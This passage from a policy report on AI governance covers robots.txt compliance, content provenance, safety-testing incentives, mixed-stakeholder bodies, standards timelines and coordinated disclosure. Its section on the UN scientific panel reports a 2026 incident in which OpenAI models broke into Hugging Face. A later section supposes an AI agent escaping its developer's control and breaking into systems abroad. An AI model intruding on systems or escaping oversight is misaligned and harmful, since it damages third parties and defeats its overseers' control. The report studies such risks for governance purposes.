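Compliance with robots.txt is mixed. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that AI bots bypassed it in 13.26 per cent of their requests in the second quarter of 2025, about four times the earlier share. TollBit sells bot monitoring and content licences, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. In the first half of 2026, about 15 per cent of the page-fetching agents TollBit identified in Europe reached pages that robots.txt disallowed, according to PPC Land (2026). These agents fetch pages to answer users' questions, so a training signal would not usually apply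 to them.

Some of this is open disagreement about what the rule means. OpenAI warns in its documentation that "robots.txt rules may not apply" when a person has started the request, because it considers the agent more like someone clicking a link than a crawler. Relevant Audience's *TollBit finds 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached URLs* suggests that this exception explains most of the results for ChatGPT. Anthropic says that all three of its bots respect robots.txt. Users cannot easily tell these policies apart, and publishers can do little about either except block the bots by other means.

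Many websites try to refuse AI crawlers. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* surveyed leading sites and found that 12.7 per cent had a robots.txt rule against at least one AI crawler by name, and a further 27.2 per cent disallowed all bots. Only 1.8 per cent explicitly welcomed AI crawlers. Zyte sells tools for collecting web data, but the figures do not obviously favour its business.

The EU has given the signal more force for some developers. Cooper writes that the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI helped prompt the IETF's work, and that companies that sign the code commit to honour machine-readable preferences. If they ignore a website's preferences, the AI Office can take up the matter. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, by contrast, presents the new signal as voluntary and gives no firmer date for it than "the coming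 months". A developer that has not signed the code and sells nothing in Europe faces little risk if it ignores the signal.

### Marking where content came from

The main provenance standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. A camera or an AI image generator attaches a signed record of what made the file, and editing software can add later changes to that record. Google, OpenAI and Meta have joined the coalition's steering committee, so the companies that set the standard also make much of the content and run many of the platforms where people see it.

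Adoption is wide but patchy. Several camera makers support the standard, and OpenAI attaches records to the images its models generate. But a screenshot removes the record, and social media platforms have often stripped it from uploaded files. Someone who wants to pass off a fake as real can also use an openly available model that attaches no record.

The format is a coordination problem, since a record is useful only if other people's software can read it. Honest photographers have a reason to attach one because it helps them prove that their work is genuine, but an honest record would expose a forger's fake. People can therefore use the standard to prove where a file with a record came from, but a file without one may be either a fake or just an old photograph. This could change where people demand records. For example, a newspaper could make signing compulsory for its freelancers by buying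 only signed photographs.

Legislators have begun to require some of this. The EU's AI Act requires developers of AI systems that generate images, sound, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way. A California law passed in 2025 will, from January 2027, require large platforms to show users the provenance data in a file and bar them from knowingly removing it. The Californian approach seems more useful for C2PA, because regulators can find platforms much more easily than they can find forgers.

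### Limits on training and release

A developer can skip testing whether its model helps with biological weapons and still release a model that works perfectly well for its customers, and it gets their money sooner. Customers can't tell from the product what the developer left out. If the model later helps someone cause an epidemic, most of the victims will never have used it.

Testing is sometimes in a developer's own interest. A model that often gives wrong answers or deletes its users' files will lose customers. Early release might then be worth 2 instead of 4, and the developer would test without any threat. Market pressure may work reasonably well for such faults. The release game applies to dangers that fall mainly on other people, or that appear only after the developer has gained its lead.

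Releases are public, so the regulator's problem is usually to discover whether the developer tested properly, or whether it used a dangerous model inside the company for months before release. Voluntary safety reports help only as far as outsiders can check them. Auditors and powers to demand documents can raise *p*. Limits on training may be easier to monitor, at least while governments can track the chips.

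The size of the penalty matters as well. Suppose early release were worth an extra €500 million and the AI Office had a one in four chance of discovering that the developer had skipped its tests. The fine would have to exceed €2 billion to deter this. The AI Act caps fines at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, so a fine that large would be possible only if the company's turnover were above about €67 billion. A smaller developer might rationally take the risk. However, the Commission can also restrict or recall a model, which would take away part of the gain.

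Developers and governments do share an interest in common ways to measure danger, such as the severity scale for jailbreaks that Anthropic began drafting with other companies. Each developer may favour a test on which its own models do well, but an open standards body could manage this rivalry over standards. It would struggle to make a company hold back a model that had failed the test. Internet governance is therefore a much better guide to writing tests than to enforcing them.

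### Turning a voluntary standard into a requirement

Buyers, insurers and regulators can change the incentives to comply with a standard without changing the standard itself. Kerry (2024) explains in *Small Yards, Big Tents* that international standards are not binding in themselves, but governments can adopt them in law. The World Trade Organization encourages countries to use international standards because differing national standards can act as barriers to trade.

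A large buyer can refuse products that do not support a standard. AlgeriaTech advises companies to require support for MCP and A2A when they buy, so that no single supplier can lock them in. This only speeds up an agreement that already suits most suppliers. Requiring an independent safety certificate would do more, because a buyer sees at once that a certificate is missing, whereas a regulator has to discover that a developer skipped its tests. In the release game *p* would then be close to 1, and lost sales worth only slightly more than 1 would make testing the better choice. This works only if the developer cannot fool or pressure the auditor. Auditors already certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but the certificate covers the organisation's procedures and does not show that a particular model is safe.

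A shop that wants to accept Visa or Mastercard must follow the card industry's data security standard because its contract requires it. Cloud providers could make a similar demand of AI developers, who need computing power to run their models. But Microsoft, Google and Amazon, the largest providers, all build advanced models or have invested heavily in companies that do, so they would be enforcing the rules on their own businesses.

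An insurer can charge more to a customer that skips a precaution, or refuse to cover it at all. In 1894 American fire insurers helped to pay for the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical equipment, and today many insurers expect customers to use multi-factor authentication before they will cover cyberattacks. Insurers would find it harder to encourage precautions this way for frontier AI. They set prices largely from past claims, and no one has a useful history of claims for epidemics that a model helped to cause. The losses might also be far larger than the developer or its insurer could pay. A developer can go without insurance unless a law or an investor requires it.

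Regulators can require a standard outright or, as the EU does with harmonised standards, treat compliance with it as evidence that a company has met the law. Either approach gives the standard legal force, so companies cannot ignore it and have much more reason to send staff to the drafting meetings and argue over each clause. Kerry describes adoption in the marketplace as the main test of a standard's quality, and engineers can ignore a voluntary standard that works badly. He urges governments not to take over the drafting. He wants the US government to lead only where it has precise security interests, such as its own defence purchases, and the EU to use its power to write specifications sparingly. This is good advice for message formats, where bad design soon shows, but it is less convincing for safety tests, because companies could favour a test that is too easy.

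## What mixed AI bodies have achieved so far

Supporters of multi-stakeholder governance expect companies and governments to behave differently when researchers, engineers and campaigners help to write the rules. Sceptics think this will improve their public image without changing their conduct. Several AI bodies with mixed membership now have a record relevant to this disagreement, but it consists mostly of documents. Publishing guidance on labelling fake videos, for example, changes conduct only if a platform labels a video that it would otherwise have left unlabelled.

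### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, and Apple joined a year later. The non-profit writes voluntary guidance on developing and using AI. It has more than 120 partner organisations, most of them from civil society, according to *Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2025). Companies support it with donations, and foundations provide a growing share of its money. Charities and other public-benefit groups pay no dues. The partners listed in its *Annual Report 2025* include the American Civil Liberties Union, the BBC, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Anthropic, xAI or Mistral AI.

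The Partnership's board includes both industry and public-benefit members. Its chair works for Apple, and the two directors who joined in 2025 came from Google DeepMind and the Why Not Lab, a consultancy that works with trade unions. But the board governs only the Partnership itself, and partner companies face no penalty for ignoring its guidance.

Access Now, a digital rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership on AI in 2020 after about a year as a member. In its resignation letter, it complained that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking. It had hoped to influence corporate behaviour, but did not find that the Partnership had changed member companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition and other mass surveillance technology. The Partnership had published an educational resource on facial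 recognition but taken no position on whether anyone should use the technology, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change*.

The complaint about facial recognition stems from members' conflicting goals. A group that includes both companies developing a technology and campaigners who want to ban it can probably agree on an explanation of the technology but not on a ban. The complaint about corporate attitudes is more damaging, though it is one member's judgement after a year. In June 2020, a few months before the letter, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had all restricted their sales of facial recognition, at least to police. The protests at the time over the murder of George Floyd seem a likelier cause than anything the Partnership had published.

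Claire Leibowicz studied two of the Partnership's projects on synthetic media, meaning images, video and sound that AI has generated or heavily altered. The Partnership helped govern a Facebook competition for software that detects deepfakes, and it wrote the Synthetic Media Framework, voluntary guidance for those who build the tools, create the content or distribute it. Eighteen organisations formally took part in at least one of the projects, including TikTok, OpenAI, the BBC and WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video.

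Leibowicz held hour-long interviews with 23 people. Thirteen came from organisations that had taken part: seven from industry, three from civil society and three from the media. The other ten were North American and European policymakers who had not taken part. Many interviewees valued voluntary guidance as a first step that helps people agree on norms and can later inform a law. But one industry interviewee who had worked on voluntary commitments called them "not effective at motivating action of any kind" and was surprised at how hard it was to get even minimal agreement among companies. A civil society participant was surprised at how little deepfake detection had improved since the competition.

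Leibowicz asked people for their views but did not measure what their organisations did, which is the study's main limit for this report. She discloses that she works for the Partnership and led both projects. People who join such projects are also likely to believe in them, and several people she approached declined because of their employers. The interviews are good evidence of why participants found the work useful, but they cannot show that platforms label more content because of the framework.

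The Partnership has since come closer to measuring developers' conduct. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed more than 150 papers, articles and reports to see how 13 developers document their models' effects on the public, and assessed progress since 2025 on four recommended practices. The leading developers had made significant progress in sharing information about how people use their models, and moderate progress in reporting incidents and policy violations. The rest of the field had made only limited progress on incidents, and the public still does not know how common serious ones are.

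These are changes in company practice, which outsiders can check. But a developer might publish usage data because its customers want it, or because it expects a law to require it. The Partnership's review shows how the field has changed, but not how much the Partnership's own guidance contributed.

### Reporting under the Hiroshima AI Process

In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 governments adopted a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. The code lists eleven actions, such as assessing risks and reporting on them publicly. The G7 then asked the OECD to monitor how organisations apply the code. The OECD developed a questionnaire, with comments from industry, academics and civil society, and launched it in February 2025. Participating organisations answer 39 questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers.

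The OECD counts a wide range of systems as advanced AI, so the participants vary widely and include the operator of the Paris metro and a preparatory school in South Korea. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, and the OECD had published 35 more by the end of November 2026. At least 15 of the first 25 organisations had reported again, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google reported in the first round, and Amazon's only report dates from October 2025.

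Meta, xAI and Mistral AI have not submitted Hiroshima reports. No Chinese developer has either, but the framework is open only to organisations in countries that belong to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that have adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI, and China meets none of these conditions. Mistral's absence is more informative because it did sign the EU's code of practice. Signing the code helps a company show that it complies with EU law, whereas the OECD warns that a Hiroshima report does not count as compliance with any other framework.

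Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) give the fullest assessment so far in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, published in January by Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology. (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process.) They read the first 24 reports, received 110 survey replies and interviewed people who had designed the framework or worked for companies and civil society groups. They found respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the survey mostly reached people who already follow AI policy. Even among these respondents, about half knew of the framework but not in detail.

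Bogen and colleagues found the reports hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described practices across the company, one concentrated on particular models and ten mixed the two. Their annex lists Microsoft's report at 60 pages and Anthropic's at 10. Many of the questions were about whether an organisation did something, not how. A customer wanting to know how good a company's safety tests were would usually learn only that the company ran some. Few reports gave error rates or other results, and most did not clearly separate current practices from planned ones. Some of the leading developers, which could have given the most detail, instead pointed readers to documents they had already published.

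Nobody checks the answers before publication. Da Mota, Hall and Osborne (2025), in *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7*, point out that an organisation could get its facts wrong, or describe poor practices, and still receive the framework's badge. They propose a multi-stakeholder council to review the reports and want governments to make reporting compulsory. At a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, several people strongly objected to a milder step, a draft scoring system presented by researchers, saying that rankings would discourage companies from taking part.

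That meeting followed interviews with 11 of the first 19 reporting organisations, described in an earlier OECD website article also called *The HAIP Reporting Framework*. Many companies said that preparing the report was as valuable as publishing it, because departments had to agree on terms and decide who was responsible for what. For example, a company that has to name the person who handles incidents may discover that it has not assigned anyone. These accounts are the best evidence that the framework has changed anything, but they come from the companies themselves, and clearer responsibilities do not necessarily make a model safer. Bogen and colleagues asked reporting organisations whether the exercise had encouraged changes to their internal policies, but their published findings give no count of the answers.

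They do note that, of the 17 organisations on the task force that informed the framework's design, fewer than half submitted a report. Some of the 17 may have had little to report because they do not build AI systems. Even so, the figure counts against the claim that companies follow rules they helped to write, especially as the framework is a questionnaire with no pass mark.

Bogen and colleagues want governments and large customers to favour organisations that file meaningful reports. They also want organisations to say which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one co-author had moved to Amazon by publication, but the analysis is not favourable to the large developers.

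### The Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus in August 2025 as a yearly meeting open to every member state. Companies, civil society, academics and the technical community may register to take part, but member states lead the process. The President of the General Assembly appoints two ambassadors to co-chair the meeting and write a non-binding summary of the discussion.

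The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that their summary put attendance at more than 3,000. There were delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 stakeholder organisations. Other published attendance totals range from 2,200 to 4,200.

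The co-chairs had consulted for six months beforehand and received more than 1,500 written submissions. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that civil society sent the largest share and that more than half of the suggestions came from Asia and Africa. Tanner and colleagues report that only governments gave top priority to capacity-building, meaning help with things like computing power, data and skills. Most other groups ranked safety first.

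The difference probably reflects what each group can hope to get from the UN. Most of the governments that took part represent countries without a frontier developer. They have little influence over how a company in California tests its models, but they can ask for training, data centres and access to chips. Researchers and campaigners have less to gain from a new data centre, and many of them study harm professionally. The submissions came from people who chose to write, so they don't measure world opinion, and a ranking for governments as a whole may hide differences between rich and poor countries. Still, if the co-chairs had consulted only governments, capacity-building would have ranked first and the UN would not have heard that other groups disagreed.

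It is harder to see an effect on the result. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas in which the co-chairs saw views converging:

- AI holds promise for development, provided that people weigh its risks and countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries benefit, so closing them needs sustained investment.
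- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, so international cooperation must include other stakeholders.

The first two points on the co-chairs' list are largely about capacity, and none is mainly about the safety of advanced AI. The list is closer to the governments' ranking than to anyone else's. However, the co-chairs were listing points of agreement. Safety had its own plenary session and may be missing from the list because participants disagreed about it.

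Civil society groups wanted the summary to go further and include prohibitions on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design and AI that makes biological or nuclear threats worse, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. None of the four areas of convergence is a prohibition. The agreement on human rights may also be weak. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) found no reference to human rights in the statements of Japan, Türkiye or the G77 and China. Its authors think universal access to AI is the theme most likely to produce real commitments, which would again suit the governments' priorities.

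The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that including every country gives the forum its legitimacy but makes it difficult to agree on anything beyond the lowest common denominator. Aneja and Gupta welcome the breadth of the consultation but note that the UN cannot turn the discussion into enforceable commitments, and that the United States took little or no part in the Dialogue. They want formal ways for evidence from civil society and affected communities to shape the agenda, because it is unclear how the co-chairs will use the suggestions they received.

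Neither assessment credits the Dialogue with changing any law or company policy, which is not surprising after one meeting. The next meeting is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, ambassadors from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, are expected to work towards common understandings on priorities.

The civil society groups also suggested that the co-chairs consult people at the IGF. Volunteers in its Policy Network on AI, which anyone can join, have written reports on how countries' AI rules fit together, and on bias, liability and AI's environmental harms. The reports contain recommendations, but their influence is as hard to trace as that of the IGF's other work.

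### The UN's scientific panel

The General Assembly resolution that created the Dialogue also set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose reports inform the yearly meeting. The Secretary-General proposed its 40 members, and the General Assembly appointed them to serve as individuals. The panel held its first meeting in March 2026 and presented a preliminary report in Geneva in July.

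The resolution asks for reports that are relevant to policy without being prescriptive, and the panel made no recommendations in its preliminary report. There is a good case for this restraint, because if the panel endorsed licensing of frontier models, for example, governments that oppose licensing could dismiss its evidence as politics. But a small ministry with no AI specialists may need advice more than another survey of research. Tony Oweke, who used to represent a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible, and that an institution loses its authority if it fails to balance the two.

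A report without recommendations is not necessarily neutral. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the panel's definition of AI. The panel adapted it from earlier wording by the OECD and in the EU's AI Act, and he argues that the changes obscure the role of the people who design and train the systems. He acknowledges that the panel attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions elsewhere in the report, but he worries that governments around the world will copy the definition.

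The panel's first thematic brief, in September, drew a similar objection. It dealt with the July incident in which OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) criticises the panel for treating the incident mainly as a failure of alignment, meaning that the models pursued goals their developer did not intend. The paper sees it primarily as a failure of corporate oversight, for which liability rules already exist. It also criticises the panel as opaque.

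Both explanations can be true, since a company can fail to supervise a model that also behaves in ways nobody wanted. A scientific panel can reasonably explain the model's behaviour, and a court may be better placed to decide what the company owes. But the panel's emphasis can influence what officials do, even if it recommends nothing. An official who reads about misalignment will probably think of funding technical research, while one who reads about poor supervision will think of fines.

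There are also doubts about the panel's independence. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleges that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies whose work it has assessed. Such ties do not show that a donor influenced the text, and they would be hard to avoid altogether because AI companies and their backers pay for much of AI research. This difficulty is a reason to publish members' interests in detail and to have people without such ties lead work on particular companies.

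The panel has gained access to governments. Yoshua Bengio, its co-chair, attended a Security Council meeting on AI two days after the date on the September brief. It is not yet known whether any government has acted differently because of the panel's work.

### What a fair test would need

The better behaviour of companies in a mixed body is weak evidence that the body improved it, because companies that already have good practices have more reason to join. Some companies seem to disclose little to anyone, whatever bodies exist. xAI and Mistral, which have not filed Hiroshima reports, also did not respond to a survey from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not respond either, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

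A fair test of a body's effect on its members would need a baseline, a comparison group and conduct that outsiders can observe. As an invented example, suppose a body asks its members to publish reports of serious incidents, and an independent scorecard rates every developer's incident reporting out of 100. Over the next year, the members' average rises from 40 to 55, while non-members' average rises from 30 to 40.

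| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 40 | 55 | +15 |
| Non-members | 30 | 40 | +10 |

Members' scores rose by 15 points and non-members' by 10, so the body's effect is better estimated at 5 points than at 15. The final 15-point gap between the two groups also overstates the effect, because members were already 10 points ahead. Even the 5-point estimate assumes that members would otherwise have improved as much as non-members. If they joined because they were already planning to publish more, the body may have contributed nothing.

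Existing studies meet only some of these conditions. The Partnership on AI's review has a baseline and looks at public documents, but it compares leading developers with the rest of the field, not members with non-members. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), by researchers including Percy Liang and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, takes a similar approach and scores developers on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. This counts against the view that voluntary bodies were making the industry more open, but part of the fall may come from the addition of new indicators and new companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. A test would have to score the same companies on the same indicators in both years.

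Laws also complicate the comparison. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, reports that organisations in the first Hiroshima round emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. If a company improves its risk assessments in the same year that it files a report and prepares for the AI Act, the Act may well be the cause. Comparing it with a non-reporting company that faces the same European duties would help to separate the effect of reporting from that of the Act.

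Comparing members with non-members can also hide a body's success. Anyone can read the Partnership's guidance, so a company outside it may follow the same advice, which would shrink the difference between the two groups even though the guidance had worked. There are also so few frontier developers that one company's change of policy could alter the average. Researchers would need to trace individual decisions too, by finding out when a company changed a rule, who proposed it and whether the same idea had appeared in the body's drafts. This would be easier if companies explained in their reports how their practices have changed over time and whether the Hiroshima framework or something else prompted the change, as Bogen and colleagues suggest.

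The Global Dialogue has almost no comparison group, because most of the world's governments attended. Researchers could instead follow a specific request, such as funding for computing power in countries that lack it, and see whether the money arrives. The Hiroshima framework is better suited to a comparison, because its eligibility rules exclude organisations from 13 countries whose governments support the process, including Indonesia, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. If the OECD admitted these countries in stages, researchers could compare companies that had just become eligible with similar ones still waiting. Few of these companies build frontier models, so the results would apply more to ordinary AI companies than to the leading developers.

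## Speed and secrecy

The IETF and ICANN usually take years to agree on a rule, and they do most of the work in public. In 2026 the leading AI companies were releasing new models every couple of months, and some of what they learned about the risks was too dangerous to publish. This pace and the need for secrecy make it hard to govern advanced AI by open consensus, although internet engineers have more experience of keeping secrets than one would expect from their public mailing lists.

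### How long a rule takes

Huitema (2021), in *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018*, found that 20 randomly chosen IETF documents took an average of three years and four months, all but about six months of it in working groups. McQuistin and colleagues found a similar median for 2020, 1,170 days. Huston (2024), in *Making an RFC in Today's IETF*, put the usual time at six to eight years, about twice as long as the other estimates. He also calculated that only one draft in five is published.

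Some of this time improves the standard. While the IETF worked on TLS 1.3, researchers checked its security mathematically, and trials on real networks exposed problems when the text was almost ready. Other delays achieve nothing. Another document in Huitema's sample, which advised engineers to stop using two obsolete and possibly broken ciphers in the login system Kerberos, took 18 months. For much of a 280-day stretch, it waited for senior engineers to decide how to label an older document, and nobody was pushing that discussion forward. It then waited another 99 days, mostly because one of its authors was busy with other IETF duties.

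ICANN's staff estimated in 2012 that an average policy took 620 days from the first formal request to the Board's vote, according to Domain Incite. Eight earlier policies took between 415 and 1,073 days. The rules for the second round of new top-level domains took far longer. According to ICANN's GNSO, its council requested the issue report on 24 June 2015, and the Board first adopted recommendations on 16 March 2023. The Board dealt with the last of them in June 2024. ICANN (2026) opened the new round on 30 April 2026, more than 14 years after it opened the previous one in January 2012.

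AI companies move much faster. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and released Mythos 5 on 9 June. OpenAI got the US government's agreement to a broad launch of GPT-5.6 in early July, and on 1 September said its next model, Astra, would follow soon, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

| Process | Measured from | Measured to | Time |
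|---|---|---|---|
| IETF document published in 2020 (median) | First draft | Publication | 1,170 days |
| ICANN policy (average, 2012 estimate) | Request for issue report | Board vote | 620 days |
| ICANN policy for the second round of new domains | Request for issue report | First Board adoption | 2,822 days |
| Anthropic's Mythos models | Announcement of Mythos | Release of Mythos 5 | About 2 months |
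| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Astra | Clearance for GPT-5.6 | Announcement of Astra's release | About 8 weeks |

At that rate, a company could release about 19 models while the IETF wrote one standard. But frequent releases don't necessarily make a standard out of date. Google released more than 30 versions of its Chrome browser while the IETF was working on TLS 1.3, and none of them made the standard out of date, because browsers still needed the same thing from it.

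New models make some rules outdated sooner than others. A duty to report serious incidents within three days should suit the models of 2028 as well as those of 2026. A list of required safety tests could go out of date much sooner, because a new model may be able to do something that nobody thought to test. OpenAI said that Astra had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability, and the company at first limited the strongest of those capabilities to trusted testers.

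The comparison also doesn't show that wide participation causes the delay. The EU's code of practice had more participants than ICANN's working group but took only about ten months, because independent experts could settle the text without reaching consensus. ICANN's policy council, the GNSO Council, studied why the Board had started rejecting policies that the community had spent years agreeing on. Its *GNSO Council Small Team on Board Readiness Final Report* (2025) draws on 19 interviews, three of them trial runs with the team's own members. Interviewees complained that in groups open to everyone, people came and went, reopened settled questions and gave way to those whose employers paid them to attend. Even an interviewee who favoured open groups agreed that groups of chosen representatives reached consensus sooner. Others valued open groups because outsiders could watch them work.

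An AI body could therefore be several times faster than ICANN if it limited its seats or let an editor decide, but it would still be too slow to judge a particular model. Executive Order 14409 gives the US government at most 30 days with a model before other trusted partners get access, and none of the bodies described here has agreed on anything difficult that quickly. Somebody with the authority to act alone would have to judge individual models.

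### How internet operators keep secrets

Publishing a detailed report on how a model could help someone make a biological weapon might help someone make one. Developers also hide their training methods and model weights from competitors. An outsider who is refused a test report often can't tell whether the reason is safety or competition, and a company with poor safeguards can use either to hide them. But the two kinds of secret should not last equally long. Engineers can usually publish a security flaw once it has been fixed, while a company may want to keep a trade secret for as long as it has competitors.

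Internet operators have dealt with dangerous technical secrets since at least 1988. In November of that year, a self-copying program disabled a large share of the computers then online, and the US government responded by funding a coordination centre, CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC takes reports of security flaws and passes them to the companies that can fix them. Many countries and large companies now have their own incident response teams, which exchange information through the association FIRST. Some network operators also use closed mailing lists, which newcomers can join only if existing members vouch for them.

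Most of these groups practise coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw privately tells the makers of the affected software, gives them time to prepare a fix and then publishes the details. CERT/CC normally publishes after 45 days even if no fix is ready, so a company cannot keep a flaw secret by doing nothing.

### The domain name flaw of 2008

Early in 2008, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the domain name system while looking for a faster way to stream video. When a server looks up a web address, it accepts the first reply that carries the right identification number, one of about 65,000. An attacker who guessed the number could send the server's users to a fake bank website. Servers store answers for a while, which had limited how often an attacker could guess, but Kaminsky found a way around that limit. His test attacks took as little as ten seconds, according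 to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008).

Kaminsky rang Paul Vixie, whose non-profit maintained the most widely used domain name software. Vixie understood the problem within a minute and asked him never to discuss it over a mobile phone again. They then invited 16 experts and suppliers to a meeting at Microsoft's offices near Seattle on 31 March. Many did not learn why they had come until Kaminsky showed his slides, according to Santa Clara Magazine's *Internet, we have a problem*. Microsoft, Cisco and Sun sent people, and the US government also took part. Sophos credits US-CERT, a government response team, with helping bring the companies together. O'Connor (2008) recalls in *DNS* that his team at Microsoft reviewed the list of invitees.

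The group chose a partial fix that raised the number of guesses an attacker needed from tens of thousands to billions. The fix also disguised the flaw, which mattered because attackers study fixes to find out what was wrong. For the same reason, a company that released its fix early would have endangered everyone else's customers. The companies all released their fixes on 8 July, 99 days after the meeting, and Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate about the details for 30 days.

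The secret lasted 13 days. Network administrators had to change essential servers without knowing why, and the fix did not work with some firewalls. Two well-known researchers, Thomas Ptacek and Dino Dai Zovi, suspected that Kaminsky was exaggerating to promote a conference talk, until he convinced them by explaining the flaw privately. The German researcher Halvar Flake thought that silence did more harm than discussion, and he published a guess about the flaw. A full explanation then appeared on the website of Ptacek's employer, which took it down too late to keep the flaw secret. CircleID (2008) dates the leak to 21 July, the publication of attack code to 23 July and reports of the first possible attacks to 28 July.

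Kaminsky publicly explained the flaw in full on 6 August. By then 70 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, had installed the fix, but 30 to 40 per cent of the internet's name servers were still vulnerable.

The secrecy seems to have been worth it, because the main suppliers had a fix available before attackers had the details. But this success also depended heavily on luck. Nobody had put Kaminsky in charge. A researcher with fewer contacts might not have got those people into one room, and a dishonest one could have sold the flaw.

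Open bodies did the slower work. The IETF was already drafting advice on resisting forged replies, and published it in January 2009. In July 2010, ICANN, the US government and the company that maintained the root zone added cryptographic signatures to the zone, which let servers check that the zone's records are genuine.

### Incident reports and the US-China channel

Under California's law and the EU's code of practice, AI developers report serious incidents to public authorities, which can investigate and, in some cases, impose penalties. But in 2008, the crucial step was to tell the other suppliers that had the same flaw. A trick that defeats one model's safeguards may also work on a competitor's, and a regulator that receives a confidential report might not be able to warn the competitor in time. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading American developers, resembles the 2008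 group more closely, because its members agreed in 2025 to confidentially share information about vulnerabilities and threats with one another.

Governments have begun to build their own channel. On 25 September 2026, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) The Chinese government confirmed it the next day in almost the same words, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments also set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and planned the next exchange for November.

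US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the planned US-China channel would carry rapid warnings about serious AI incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Each government should be able to warn the other about its own models. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, how serious an incident had to be to warrant an alert, or what would happen after one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

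The channel could be most useful if an AI agent escaped its developer's control and broke into systems in the other country, whose government might otherwise take the break-in for a deliberate attack. But a warning would also tell a rival what the model can do, so each government has a reason to delay. Each government can pass on only what it has learned from its own developers. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis. This is sensible, because an official may not believe a first alert from a counterpart she has never spoken to.

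A narrow channel between two states leaves out everyone else, including countries where the harm might occur. It suits the White House's position against global governance of AI. Two days before the announcement, Michael Kratsios of the White House had again warned the UN Security Council against such governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

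### The withheld cryptographic findings

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates. They say there is no immediate threat to the public, but they want everyone to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which uses newer methods based on different mathematics. They plan to move their own systems by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

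Unlike the 2008 group, the companies have set no date for publishing the details, and they do not say they have told anyone outside the US government. They also do not name the affected algorithms, so a bank that wants to follow their advice does not know which systems to replace first. Official warnings three days earlier had made this uncertainty worse. Three US agencies, including the NSA, saw no immediate and widespread threat, while a notice from the NSA alone described "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings rattled markets and that the government and the companies then coordinated their statements to calm people.

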